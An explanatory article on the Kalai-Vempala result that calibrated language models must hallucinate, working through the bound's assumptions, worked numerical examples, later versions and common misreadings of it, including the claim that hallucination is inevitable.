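# What calibration-based hallucination bounds do and do not imply

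## The claim that language models must hallucinate

A calibration-based hallucination bound is a proven minimum rate at which a language model will produce false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the best-known one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They showed that a model whose output probabilities match the text it learned from must state falsehoods at a certain rate about facts that follow no pattern. The paper was released in 2023 and published in 2024 at STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, so citations give either year. Journalists and librarians have since taken this line of work as proof that hallucination is inevitable, a reading that Kalai and Vempala reject. Whether a particular claim follows from the bound depends on conditions that short citations often leave out.

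### Pretraining, post-training and hallucination

A language model is formally a probability distribution over strings of text. A phone keyboard uses these probabilities to predict the next word, and a chatbot uses them to write, by drawing each successive word at random in proportion to its probability.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model generates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

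Developers train such models in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model to assign high probability to the text in a very large collection. Nobody marks the sentences in that text as true or false, so the resulting base model has learned only what people's writing looks like. Post-training is any later training that changes the base model's behaviour, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of sample answers to adjust the model. The chatbots people use have gone through both stages, but the bound concerns base models.

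A model can predict text well and still write false statements. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with an invented sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but a model that makes up whole sentences of this type will nearly always write something false, however natural the sentences sound.

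### Calibration and the missing mass

The idea of calibration comes from the study of forecasts, and the statistician A. P. Dawid explained it in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. This is a weak requirement. As Kalai and Vempala point out, a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning also meets it, but is of little use.

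Kalai and Vempala applied the idea to generated text. If a model has generative calibration, the statements that it generates with a probability of one in a million each also have an average probability of one in a million in the training distribution (the source of the training documents), and the same holds at every other level. Confidence calibration, a more familiar property, compares a model's answers with the truth rather than with the training distribution. Among the answers that a model with this property gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct, and so on for other levels.

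The bound also depends on the missing mass, the probability that the next fact drawn from the training distribution is absent from the training data. Nobody can observe this directly. A method that goes back to Alan Turing, published by I. J. Good in 1953, estimates it from the training data alone by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once by the number of documents. For language models, this estimate is called the monofact rate.

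Suppose a collection holds ten documents, each giving one person's birthday. Two famous people appear in three documents each, and four other people appear in one each. Four facts appear only once, so the monofact rate is 4/10, and about 40% of further documents from the same source should give a birthday that the first ten did not contain. This is because if we set aside each document in turn and look for its fact in the other nine, it is missing four times out of ten. The estimate is crude with so few documents, but its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of their number.

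### The 2023 result

The result is that a base model with generative calibration must hallucinate about arbitrary facts at roughly the monofact rate or higher. An arbitrary fact is one that nobody can infer from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. Kalai and Vempala call any piece of information of this type, true or false, a "factoid", so a hallucination in their formal model is a generated factoid that is not a fact.

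The birthday example illustrates the argument if the collection is scaled up to a realistic size with the same proportions, since ten documents are too few for the theorem to yield anything. About 40% of the statements in the training distribution are then birthdays missing from the collection. A model that only repeated its training documents would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated because it would give zero probability to that 40%. A calibrated model has to spread roughly 40% of its output over birthdays that are not in its training documents. Those documents don't show which dates are right, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so nearly all of that 40% is false.

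Kalai and Vempala's minimum hallucination rate applies even when the training data contain no errors. They also assume a world that does not change, at most one fact per document, and no prompts that might mislead the model. They argue that hallucination will often be worse under real conditions, but acknowledge that some features of the real world, such as documents that contain several facts, might lower the minimum rate.

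The result does not cover systematic facts, such as sums and spellings, which follow from a rule that a model can learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper of the same name, illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. Given millions of labelled pictures, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels are the animals' birthdays instead, it will keep making mistakes however advanced it is, because birthdays follow no pattern that it could learn from the pictures.

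*Innovation* (2026), a later paper that extends the bound, separates two claims in it. The first is that a calibrated model hallucinates at all once the missing mass is larger than the error term, and the second is that it does so at a rate close to the missing mass. The second claim is the interesting one, because most language models assign every possible string at least a tiny probability and so trivially hallucinate sometimes. As Kalai and Vempala note, this hardly matters if the probability of hallucinating is small enough. The bound implies that for some kinds of fact it is not small. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

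### "Hallucination is inevitable"

Public accounts of the result often leave out its condition. *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI* (McKissock, 2025), a post on a university library's blog, cites the 2025 paper for the view that hallucination is mathematically inevitable and that better engineering cannot remove it. The post also refers to a *Computerworld* article whose headline presents this as an admission by OpenAI. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* likewise attributes to the company the view that language models will always hallucinate. McKissock's advice to check what a chatbot writes is sound, but it does not depend on a theorem, since it would be just as sound if hallucination were merely common.

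Kalai and Vempala disclaimed this reading from the start, writing in their introduction that the bound should "*not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". They regard it as consistent with developers' existing practice of following pretraining with post-training that lowers the hallucination rate and worsens calibration. The 2025 paper has a paragraph headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". OpenAI's post lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception and responds: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." Abstaining means giving a response such as "I don't know", which makes no factual claim. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, Vempala (2025) goes further and sees no reason why post-training could not, in principle, reduce hallucination to zero.

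"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) argues that language models do not have to hallucinate. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which sells language models and has an interest in denying that they are incurably unreliable, but the conclusion follows from the form of the theorem. If every calibrated model errs on certain facts, then a model that does not err on them is not calibrated. The theorem therefore shows that a model cannot be both calibrated and truthful on those facts, but a developer can give up calibration. The paper also gives a counterexample, a program that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

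The counterexample would also make a poor assistant. It shows that a language model can avoid hallucinating, but not how much useful knowledge a developer would have to sacrifice to make a real chatbot do the same. The heading about base models is also a little too strong if taken literally. Kalai and colleagues describe base models that make no errors, such as one that always outputs "I don't know" and one that recites random training documents. These models fail at the task of pretraining, which is to approximate the distribution of the text. The mathematics applies to base models that perform this task well on a finite amount of data.

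Some of the confusion comes from how the sources are worded. The title of the 2023 paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", gives the condition for "must" in the single word "calibrated". OpenAI also states, in its list of misconceptions, that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that a model could find. Accuracy there means the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so an abstention lowers it without being an error. A model could therefore fall well short of 100% and still never hallucinate, but a hurried reader may take OpenAI's statement as an admission that errors are permanent.

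### Three versions of the theorem

The bound now has three main versions, and their numbering conflicts. The 2023 paper covers text generated without a prompt and leaves out abstention. In September 2025 Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, released a preprint with a more general argument that links the errors a model generates to its errors on the Is-It-Valid problem, the task of classifying a candidate output as valid or erroneous. The bound for arbitrary facts becomes a special case of this argument and now covers prompts and "I don't know" responses. This bound uses the singleton rate, which adapts the monofact rate to questions by measuring the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. The preprint also argues that hallucinations persist after post-training because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

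*Nature* published the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), online on 22 April 2026 and in print on 28 May. It keeps the mathematics and adds an experiment on how scoring rules affect four commercial models. The new title shifts the emphasis from pretraining to evaluation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues now blame hallucination on the goals that developers set in training and on benchmarks that reward guessing, and they deny that it is "an inherent LLM deficiency" (LLM stands for large language model). The abstract nonetheless mentions "unavoidable errors" on facts that lack repeated support in the training data. That phrase refers to pretraining, which a reader could easily miss out of context.

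| Result | Kalai and Vempala, 2023 | Kalai and colleagues, 2025 preprint | Kalai and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in general, without prompts | not covered | Corollary 1 | Theorem 1 |
| Errors in general, with prompts | not covered | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 |
| Arbitrary facts | Corollary 1 (no prompts, no abstention) | Theorem 2 | Theorem 3 |
| Multiple choice with one correct answer | not covered | Theorem 3 | Theorem 4 |

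The 2023 paper also has a Theorem 1, a more technical statement from which its corollaries follow. A reference to "Theorem 1" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which version the writer used.

### Questions to ask of a claim that cites the bound

A reader can ask six questions about any claim that rests on one of these papers. A claim that fails any of them may still be true, but it needs other support.

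1. Which facts does the claim concern? The bound has force for arbitrary facts that appear once in the training data. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.
2. Which errors does it concern? A model that miscounts the letters in a word has made an error, but no fact was missing from its training data.
3. Which kind of calibration does the claim assume, and does the model in question have it? The 2023 bound needs generative calibration, and evidence about confidence calibration does not establish that. Post-training may also have removed the calibration that a base model had.
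4. May the model abstain? A bound on how often a base model errs does not limit how often a later version of it can say "I don't know".
5. What can the model look up? With a search engine or a database it may find a birthday that its training data never contained.
6. Is this the right theorem? Other proofs that hallucination is unavoidable start from different assumptions, and writers sometimes cite one result for the conclusion of another.

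## Reading the lower bound term by term

The 2023 bound is the monofact rate minus three quantities. Any of the three can be large enough to cancel the monofact rate, and then the theorem still holds but sets no minimum on hallucination. Quoting the monofact rate as the minimum assumes that all three are small, which a reader can test by putting numbers into the formula.

### The setting

Kalai and Vempala begin with a large but finite set of factoids of one kind, such as every combination of a person, a meal, a place and a date. They treat the world as a random draw that determines which of these factoids are facts and how often documents mention each one. The people who train a model see only n documents sampled from the result, and they apply a training algorithm to those documents. In one of the paper's examples, the draw picks a fixed number of facts at random, puts them in a random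 order and makes each one rarer than the one before it, following a power law. A few facts then appear in many of the documents, while many others rarely appear.

The theorem rests on five assumptions about this setting:

- Each document contains at most one factoid. Two documents that express the same factoid in different words count as two mentions of it.
- The training documents contain no errors, and every fact has some chance of appearing in a document.
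- The documents are independent samples from a world that does not change.
- Falsehoods far outnumber facts. There are at most e^(−s) facts for each falsehood, where s is the sparsity. If s is 13.8, for example, there is at most one fact per million falsehoods.
- The world is regular. Given the training data, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be a fact ("regular facts") and has the same expected probability of appearing in the next document ("regular probabilities").

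Regularity, the most important of these, requires only that nothing in the training data indicates that one unseen factoid is likelier than another. This fails if, for example, a person eats the same lunch every day. Some facts can still be more common than others, as in the power-law example.

The assumption about errors also determines what counts as true. *Innovation* points out that the framework treats anything the source of the documents could contain as a fact, and has no notion of truth based on meaning. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain is therefore a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala chose this definition for simplicity, and they state that separating truth from what documents contain would need more notation but would not change the results.

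Finally, the model generates its documents without a prompt. Prompts could raise or lower the hallucination rate. A prompt that already contains the whole document leaves the model nothing to get wrong, while one that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" may have no true continuation. The rate in the theorem therefore describes only unprompted text, and it can be quite different from the share of users' questions that the model answers wrongly.

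### The inequality

Corollary 1 of the 2023 paper is the version that most people quote. For any training algorithm, with probability at least 1 − η,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/η − √(6 ln(6/η)/n).

The hallucination rate is the probability that a document generated by the model contains a false factoid. The number η is the failure probability that the reader is willing to accept, so η = 0.01 gives a statement with 99% confidence. (The paper writes δ for η.)

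The monofact rate is the only term that raises the lower bound, and it appears because it estimates the missing mass. The estimate is not specific to language. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) notes that in biology, the missing mass helps researchers decide how many more genomes to sequence. More data does not always lower the monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in data following a power law, a constant share of the items often appears exactly once, even as the dataset grows.

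Miscalibration measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the model is from generative calibration. To calculate it, we group factoids to which the model gives similar probabilities and average the training distribution within each group. Miscalibration is the largest difference, over all sets of factoids, between the model's probability for a set and the averaged distribution's probability for it. For example, if unseen birthdays have a total probability of 0.20 in the averaged distribution and the model gives them 0.05, miscalibration is at least 0.15. The groups can be formed in several ways, and "calibrated" has other meanings that the theorem does not use.

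Pretraining rewards prediction, but the penalty is for miscalibration because fairly good prediction does not by itself force a model to hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a model that outputs only the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary language model the remaining 1%. This model hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Its log-loss, the usual measure of prediction, is worse than the ordinary model's by at most the base-2 logarithm of 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. Replacing "calibrated" with "accurate" would therefore change the theorem.

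The sparsity term, 3e^(−s)/η, allows for the chance that the model states an unseen fact by luck. The sampling term, √(6 ln(6/η)/n), allows for error in the monofact rate as an estimate of the missing mass. Both get larger as η gets smaller, because greater confidence requires a larger allowance. Reducing η from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the sparsity term ten times larger but increases the sampling term by less than a fifth.

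The phrase "for any training algorithm" is literal. The inequality has no term for the model's architecture, size or training compute, so a larger network can lower the bound only by changing one of its terms. However, the probability 1 − η is taken over the draw of the world as well as the draw of the documents. In one particular world, an algorithm that happened to have the right facts built in would not hallucinate at all. Under the theorem, such luck is rare across the possible worlds but is not ruled out in any single one.

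In their introduction, Kalai and Vempala give a simplified form of the bound for 99% confidence. The sparsity term becomes 300 times the number of facts divided by the number of possible hallucinations, and the sampling term becomes 7/√n. They then refer to "the constant 60", which does not appear in this formula. The constant would be 60 at 95% confidence (3/0.05), not 99%, so the reference is probably left over from an earlier draft.

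### Why the inequality holds

The training documents contain only facts, so every hallucination is an unseen factoid. The hallucination rate therefore equals the model's total probability on unseen factoids minus its probability on unseen facts. The proof shows that the first probability is close to the missing mass or larger, and that the second is tiny.

A model that copied the training distribution exactly would give unseen factoids a total probability equal to the missing mass. A calibrated model only has to match the distribution's averages within groups, so some probability can move from unseen to seen factoids when a group contains both. This loss is small because there are few seen factoids. Each can gain no more than the average probability of the unseen factoids in its group. With regular probabilities, this limit is on average no more than the missing mass divided by the number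 of unseen factoids. The seen factoids are all facts, and there are at most e^(−s) facts for each unseen factoid, so the expected total loss is at most e^(−s).

If the model is not perfectly calibrated, it may give the unseen factoids less probability than these averages do. Miscalibration is defined as the largest such difference over any set of factoids, so the shortfall on the unseen ones cannot exceed it. Subtracting the miscalibration therefore covers the worst case.

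The remaining step concerns the probability that the trained model assigns to unseen factoids. Under regularity, each of these factoids has the same chance of being true, which is at most e^(−s). So on average, at most e^(−s) of the model's probability falls on unseen truths, however the model distributes it. *Innovation* explains why neither spreading nor concentrating the probability helps. A model that spreads it widely puts most of it on falsehoods because truths are rare, and a model that concentrates it on a few unseen factoids has no information about which ones are true.

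*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) identifies this as the pivotal step and concludes that if almost none of a model's probability can fall on unseen truths, no learning algorithm can make discoveries in this setting. To explain how language models do make discoveries, the paper replaces regularity with the assumption that the data make some unseen statements more plausible than others. The conclusion that discovery is impossible under regularity is a useful check on any application of the bound, because if a model regularly gets unseen facts of some kind right, those facts do not meet the theorem's assumptions.

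Together, these steps imply that the hallucination rate falls short of the missing mass minus miscalibration by at most 2e^(−s) on average. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Kalai and Vempala apply Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. They set k to 3/(2η), which gives the sparsity term of 3e^(−s)/η and uses two thirds of the permitted failure probability. The remaining third is reserved for replacing the missing mass with the monofact rate. The two differ by at most 1/n on average, and known results limit how far each can deviate from its average. The sampling term covers both deviations.

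### A worked example

Suppose that a training set has 1,000,000 documents, a monofact rate of 0.20 and one fact for every million falsehoods, so that e^(−s) is 10^(−6). The model's miscalibration is 0.03, and we want 99% confidence, so η is 0.01. The sparsity term is 3 × 10^(−6)/0.01 = 0.0003. The sampling term is √(6 ln(600)/1,000,000), or about 0.0062. The minimum hallucination rate is then

0.20 − 0.03 − 0.0003 − 0.0062 ≈ 0.16.

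At least about 16% of the documents this model generates contain a false factoid. Miscalibration accounts for nearly all of the difference between this bound and 20%.

If miscalibration is 0.25 instead, the right-hand side is about −0.06. A hallucination rate cannot be negative, so the inequality holds for every model and gives no information about this one. The model may still hallucinate often, but the theorem no longer implies that it does. The table shows the effect of changing one input while holding the others fixed.

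| Change to the example | Right-hand side | Minimum hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.164 | about 16% |
| Miscalibration of 0.25 instead of 0.03 | −0.056 | none |
| Monofact rate of 0.02 instead of 0.20 | −0.016 | none |
| 10,000 documents instead of 1,000,000 | 0.108 | about 11% |
| 1,000 documents instead of 1,000,000 | −0.026 | none |
| η of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 0.160 | about 16% |
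| One fact per 364 falsehoods instead of one per million | −0.660 | none |

The last row covers birthdays given as a day and a month, for which the sparsity term is about 0.82. Even if birthdays meet the theorem's other assumptions, the 2023 bound therefore gives no minimum for them at 99% confidence when the monofact rate is 0.20. The term is this large because Markov's inequality is crude, not because a model could guess birthdays well. On average, lucky guesses and the averaging within groups lower the minimum by only about half a percentage point. At 90% confidence, the sparsity term falls to about 0.08 and the bound gives a minimum of about 8%. If the factoids include the year of birth, there are tens of thousands of false dates for each true one, and the problem disappears.

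The inequality also gives the minimum miscalibration at a given hallucination rate. To hallucinate only 5% of the time, the model in the example would need a miscalibration of at least 0.14. For a model that only repeated its training documents, the minimum would be about 0.19. A low measured hallucination rate on arbitrary facts with a high monofact rate therefore points to poor calibration and does not contradict the theorem.

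Both the monofact rate and the hallucination rate are fractions of all documents, including those that contain no factoid of the kind in question. Corollary 4 extends the result to several types of fact, with a separate monofact rate and miscalibration for each, but the denominator is still all documents. If birthdays appear in 1% of the million documents, and a fifth of those documents give a birthday found nowhere else, the monofact rate for birthdays is 0.002, not 0.20. The sampling term alone is more than three times as large, so the lower bound is negative and gives no information.

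Applying the bound to the 10,000 birthday documents alone gives a minimum for the share of the model's birthday statements that are false. The monofact rate is still 0.20, but n is now 10,000 and the miscalibration must be that of the model's birthday statements. If the miscalibration is 0.03 and the sparsity is the same as in the original example, the minimum is 11%, as in the table. Anyone who concludes that the model gets 20% of these facts wrong because 20% of them appear once has skipped this calculation.

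### Dropping the assumption of regular probabilities

Regularity has two parts, and Corollary 2 uses only the first. It assumes that all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true, but allows some to have a higher expected probability of appearing than others. This weaker assumption covers more worlds, but it changes the sparsity term to 3ne^(−s)/η. In the example, the term rises from 0.0003 to 300. Since no hallucination rate can exceed 1, this makes the bound uninformative.

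The factor n comes from the step where probability moves from unseen to seen factoids. Regular probabilities kept the amount taken by each seen factoid very small. Without them, the proof can use only the fact that a factoid's expected probability of appearing is no greater than its chance of being true, which is at most e^(−s). There may be as many as n seen factoids, so the proof must count this loss n times.

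Corollary 2 is informative only if facts are rare compared with 1/n. With a million documents and 99% confidence, reducing the sparsity term to 0.01 requires about 30 billion falsehoods for each fact. *Innovation* restates the corollary with a smaller constant, which lowers the term in the example from 300 to about 100, still far too large.

The error term grows with the size of the training set, n, and can make the bound empty, but an empty bound is not evidence that the hallucination rate is low or that enough data would remove hallucination. *Innovation* also proves a version that lacks this dependence on n and does not require regular probabilities, although the minimum rate it guarantees is smaller than the missing mass by a factor of about the number of facts in the world.

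Corollary 3 keeps both parts of regularity but relaxes them, so that an unseen factoid may be up to r times as likely as the average one. The sparsity term becomes 3re^(−s)/η and does not depend on n. In the example, the lower bound stays above zero until r reaches about 545. A moderate departure from regularity therefore weakens the bound only slightly when falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one. For a kind of fact with only a few hundred false alternatives, any departure leaves no positive bound at this level of confidence. Because the corollaries give such different numbers, a reader who meets the 2023 bound in an argument needs to know which one the writer used.

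### A calibrated model that reaches the bound

Kalai and Vempala also showed that no proof could raise the minimum well above the monofact rate, by describing a calibrated algorithm that hallucinates no more often than that. The algorithm memorises every fact in the training data and calculates the monofact rate. It then generates an unseen factoid, chosen uniformly at random, with probability equal to that rate, and otherwise repeats a memorised fact chosen the same way.

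The algorithm's hallucination rate cannot exceed the monofact rate, because it outputs unseen factoids only that often. It is also well calibrated, even though it ignores how common each fact is. It assigns one probability to every seen factoid and another to every unseen one, and calibration requires only that each group has the right average. The unseen group's total probability should equal the missing mass, and the algorithm sets it to the monofact rate, which is close. With a million documents, the miscalibration is at most about 0.007 with 99% confidence.

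In the example, this algorithm would hallucinate almost exactly 20% of the time, since practically every unseen factoid it picks is false. Corollary 1 guarantees a rate of at least about 18.6% for a model with that miscalibration, so the bound is within about 1.5 percentage points of the actual rate.

The algorithm would be useless in practice, and Kalai and Vempala describe it as neither efficient nor a good language model. But its existence shows that a calibrated model can hallucinate no more often than the monofact rate, so calibration alone doesn't force every model to exceed that rate. Any claim that calibrated models must hallucinate far more often than the monofact rate needs an additional assumption.

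The upper bound applies only to this one algorithm and does not limit how often other calibrated models hallucinate, although the paper's heading, "Upper bounds on hallucination rate", could suggest otherwise. A model that generated every factoid with equal probability would also be perfectly calibrated by the paper's definition, because all the factoids would form a single group with the right average. In the example, that model would be wrong more than 99.999% of the time.

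### Neither a prediction nor a cap

A lower bound rules out hallucination rates below a certain value, but it doesn't predict which of the remaining rates a model will have. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between monofact rate and hallucination rate on bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and controlled how often the records repeated. As the monofact rate increased from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

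This supports the theorem's qualitative claim that more facts seen only once lead to more hallucination. But the monofact rate would have been a poor forecast at the upper end, where it was twice the hallucination rate that Miao and Kearns observed. Miscalibration rose with the monofact rate in these models, and the theorem allows for the lower hallucination rate because it subtracts miscalibration from the bound. Miao and Kearns considered treating the inequality as an equation with fixed coefficients, but the coefficients varied considerably with model type, capacity and data. They also reduced hallucination by up to 40% without changing the monofact rate, by repeating a small part of the training data to make the models less calibrated.

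Outsiders cannot calculate the minimum for a commercial chatbot. Companies rarely release their training data, so the monofact rate is unknown, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the kind of miscalibration they use is computationally intractable to evaluate for many models. Anyone who derives a specific percentage for a named product from this theorem alone is therefore guessing both the monofact rate and the miscalibration.

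A model can hallucinate more often than the lower bound requires. A low monofact rate means only that this particular cause of error is weak. Kalai and Vempala give the example of references to books and articles, which models were notorious for inventing. Most publications appear many times in a large collection of text, at least on their authors' web pages and in several indexes, so the monofact rate for references should be low and the bound gives little reason to expect invented ones. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause of the invented references, since a model has to store many other kinds of information in the same parameters.

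## Checking whether the facts are arbitrary

The bound sets a minimum hallucination rate for a class of facts only if nobody could infer the unseen members from the seen ones and many members appear just once in the training data. A class can easily meet only one of these conditions.

### Inference and repetition

Kalai and Vempala compare inventing a book title with producing the inequality 17 < 124398, supposing that nobody has ever written down either. Anyone who understands how to compare numbers can produce endless new inequalities correctly, but no rule produces the titles of books that exist. One way to test whether a class of facts is arbitrary is therefore to ask whether someone who had read every training document could state a new fact of that kind correctly more often than by luck. If so, the facts are at least partly systematic.

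The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues defines the condition precisely. In its model of arbitrary facts, the correct answer to each question is chosen uniformly at random from the possible answers, independent of the answers to all other questions. Knowing a million people's birthdays, for example, doesn't help someone guess another person's.

How often facts repeat matters because it shows how much the training data leave out. The model could memorise a fact that appears only once, so it need not get that fact wrong.

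The two conditions separate five kinds of fact that often come up in discussions of the bound:

| Kind of fact | Could a reader of the training data infer unseen cases? | How often does a fact appear? | Minimum from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ate what, where and when | No, unless the person has fixed habits | Often once | High |
| Birthdays | No | Many times for famous people, once or never for many others | Depends on the mix of people |
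| References to articles and books | No | Probably several times | Low or none |
| Country capitals | No | Many times | None |
| Arithmetic | Yes | Does not matter | Does not apply |

Meals are the clearest case, because nobody can work out what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, and a post about it is unlikely to be copied elsewhere. If half of such posts appear exactly once, as Kalai and Vempala imagine, a calibrated model would be wrong in about half of its statements about meals.

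Birthdays are just as hard to infer, but some are repeated far more than others. Einstein's appears in many documents, while a private person's may appear only once, in a newspaper obituary. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues add death dates and details in town meeting notes as other facts that are likely to appear only once. Birthdays given as a day and a month were a problem for the 2023 bound because each has only 364 false alternatives. The later bound subtracts 2/364 for this, or about half a percentage point, although its allowance for sampling error is larger.

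Country capitals are arbitrary facts that a model is unlikely to hallucinate. Knowing that the capital of France is Paris does not help anyone work out the capital of Australia. But capitals appear so often in the training data that their singleton rate is zero, so the bound is uninformative.

For arithmetic, the number of repetitions doesn't matter. Most long sums have never appeared in any document, yet a model that has learned to add can still get them right. Kalai and Vempala therefore exclude such statements from the set of factoids, so mistakes on them need a different explanation. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues add that spelling also follows patterns, and that spelling errors disappear as models get larger.

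The entries on repetition are judgments about how people write and publish. Kalai and his co-authors did not count how often any of these facts appears in a training set.

### Facts that are partly predictable

Few real facts are perfectly arbitrary. Corollary 3 of the 2023 paper allows for this with the parameter r, which limits how much more likely than average an unseen factoid can be. There is no lower limit, so the data may rule out some factoids completely.

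Kalai and Vempala give the example of a world in which each person eats one random food at one random place on each date. A report of someone's lunch on 3 May rules out every other lunch for that person that day, which makes the remaining factoids slightly more likely than average. Here r is roughly the total number of meals divided by the number missing from the training data, so it is about 2 if the data cover half of the meals. With 1,000 foods and 1,000 places, there are about a million false statements for each true one, as in the earlier worked example, and an r of 2 raises the sparsity term only from 0.0003 to 0.0006. Facts can therefore rule each other out without much effect on the bound.

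Predictable people have a far larger effect. Suppose one person has the same sandwich at the same café on nearly every working day, so an unseen statement that they had this lunch on a particular working day has a 90% chance of being true. The average unseen statement has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of being true, so r is at least 900,000. The bound in the worked example disappears once r passes about 545. One such person is enough to make it disappear, no matter how many others eat at random, because r depends on the single most likely unseen factoid.

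Losing the bound does not mean the model has become more truthful, because one predictable person would barely change how often it is wrong. Kalai and Vempala expect less hallucination only if there are many predictable people, because a training algorithm could then learn their habits. They preserve the bound by leaving such people out of the set of factoids. It then applies to everyone else, with a monofact rate that counts only the remaining people's meals.

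Facts can also overlap. Kalai and Vempala's invented sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a restaurant implies that she has eaten there, even if that fact appears in no document. They acknowledge that their regularity assumptions may fail for facts that are mildly systematic in this way.

Uzunoglu and colleagues extend the theory to scientific findings, which fall between arbitrary and systematic facts. They place the more plausible unseen statements in a "frontier" and assume that each has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. They treat all other unseen statements as arbitrary. When a model draws on the frontier, the expected number of truths per falsehood is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If the probabilities range from 10% to 50%, for example, the expected number is between one truth per nine falsehoods and one truth per falsehood.

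They also trained models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, using training sets with different monofact rates. They tested whether each model could exactly reproduce target outputs from after its knowledge cutoff. Models trained on data with higher monofact rates did so more often. A high monofact rate is therefore not enough to show that nearly all of a model's new statements will be false, because that also requires the facts to be arbitrary.

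### A separate minimum for each kind of fact

If there are k kinds of fact, Corollary 4 states that with probability at least 1 − η, the following holds for every kind i:

hallucination rate for i ≥ monofact rate for i − miscalibration for i − 3ke^(−s)/η − √(6 ln(6k/η)/n).

Only the first two terms vary by kind, so the minimum can be high for one kind and absent for another.

Suppose a million training documents contain meals, full dates of birth and references in the invented proportions below. For each kind, there is one fact per million falsehoods and miscalibration is 0.005. If η is 0.01, the sparsity term is 0.0009 and the sampling term is about 0.0067.

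| Kind of fact | Share of documents that contain it | Share of those documents whose fact appears nowhere else | Monofact rate | Minimum, as a share of all documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | 20% | 50% | 0.100 | 8.7% |
| Full dates of birth | 10% | 20% | 0.020 | 0.7% |
| References | 10% | 1% | 0.001 | none |

If the model also writes about meals in 20% of its documents, at least 44% of its statements about meals are false. For dates of birth, the minimum is about 7%. For references, the bound gives no minimum, although the model may still invent them for other reasons.

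None of these figures is the model's overall hallucination rate. The minimums can be added only if each document contains just one kind of fact, because otherwise a document with two errors could count twice. The overall rate depends on what the model writes about, which for a chatbot depends on what people ask. Claiming that language models must hallucinate at a particular rate is therefore incomplete without specifying the kind of fact.

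### Invented references

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala open their paper with the case of lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited non-existent cases. Yet references are their main example of a hallucination that the theorem does not explain, because most publications appear many times in a large collection of text.

Kalai and Vempala expect even papers that nobody cites to appear more than once in the training data, because authors list their work on CVs and indexes such as Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar may compete to be complete. They make an exception for very recent work, such as a paper that came out within the last day. They conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles". Citing the 2023 theorem to explain why chatbots make up references therefore contradicts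 the paper.

Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as an alternative cause. The *Nature* version broadens this to poor models in general, and notes that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training data. If this explanation is right, a developer might be able to correct invented references by changing pretraining alone. Neither paper tests it, and both infer the low monofact rate from how publishing works.

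Later evidence links invented references to how widely a paper is known. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Nineteen of the papers did not exist. For the other 81, how closely the model's reference matched the real one correlated with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, at 0.75. Above about 1,000 citations, the references were almost word for word correct. Niimi uses citation count as a stand-in for how often a reference appears in the training data. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the same hypothesis, that models recall widely cited papers and tend to make up those that appear little in the data.

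In Niimi's data, accuracy kept improving up to about 1,000 citations, which fits Kalai and Vempala's view better than the monofact explanation. A paper with 100 citations must appear in many documents, so it is unlikely to be missing from a large training set. If missing facts were the whole problem, references to such papers should already be accurate. One would expect the continued improvement if a model needs many repetitions to store a reference reliably.

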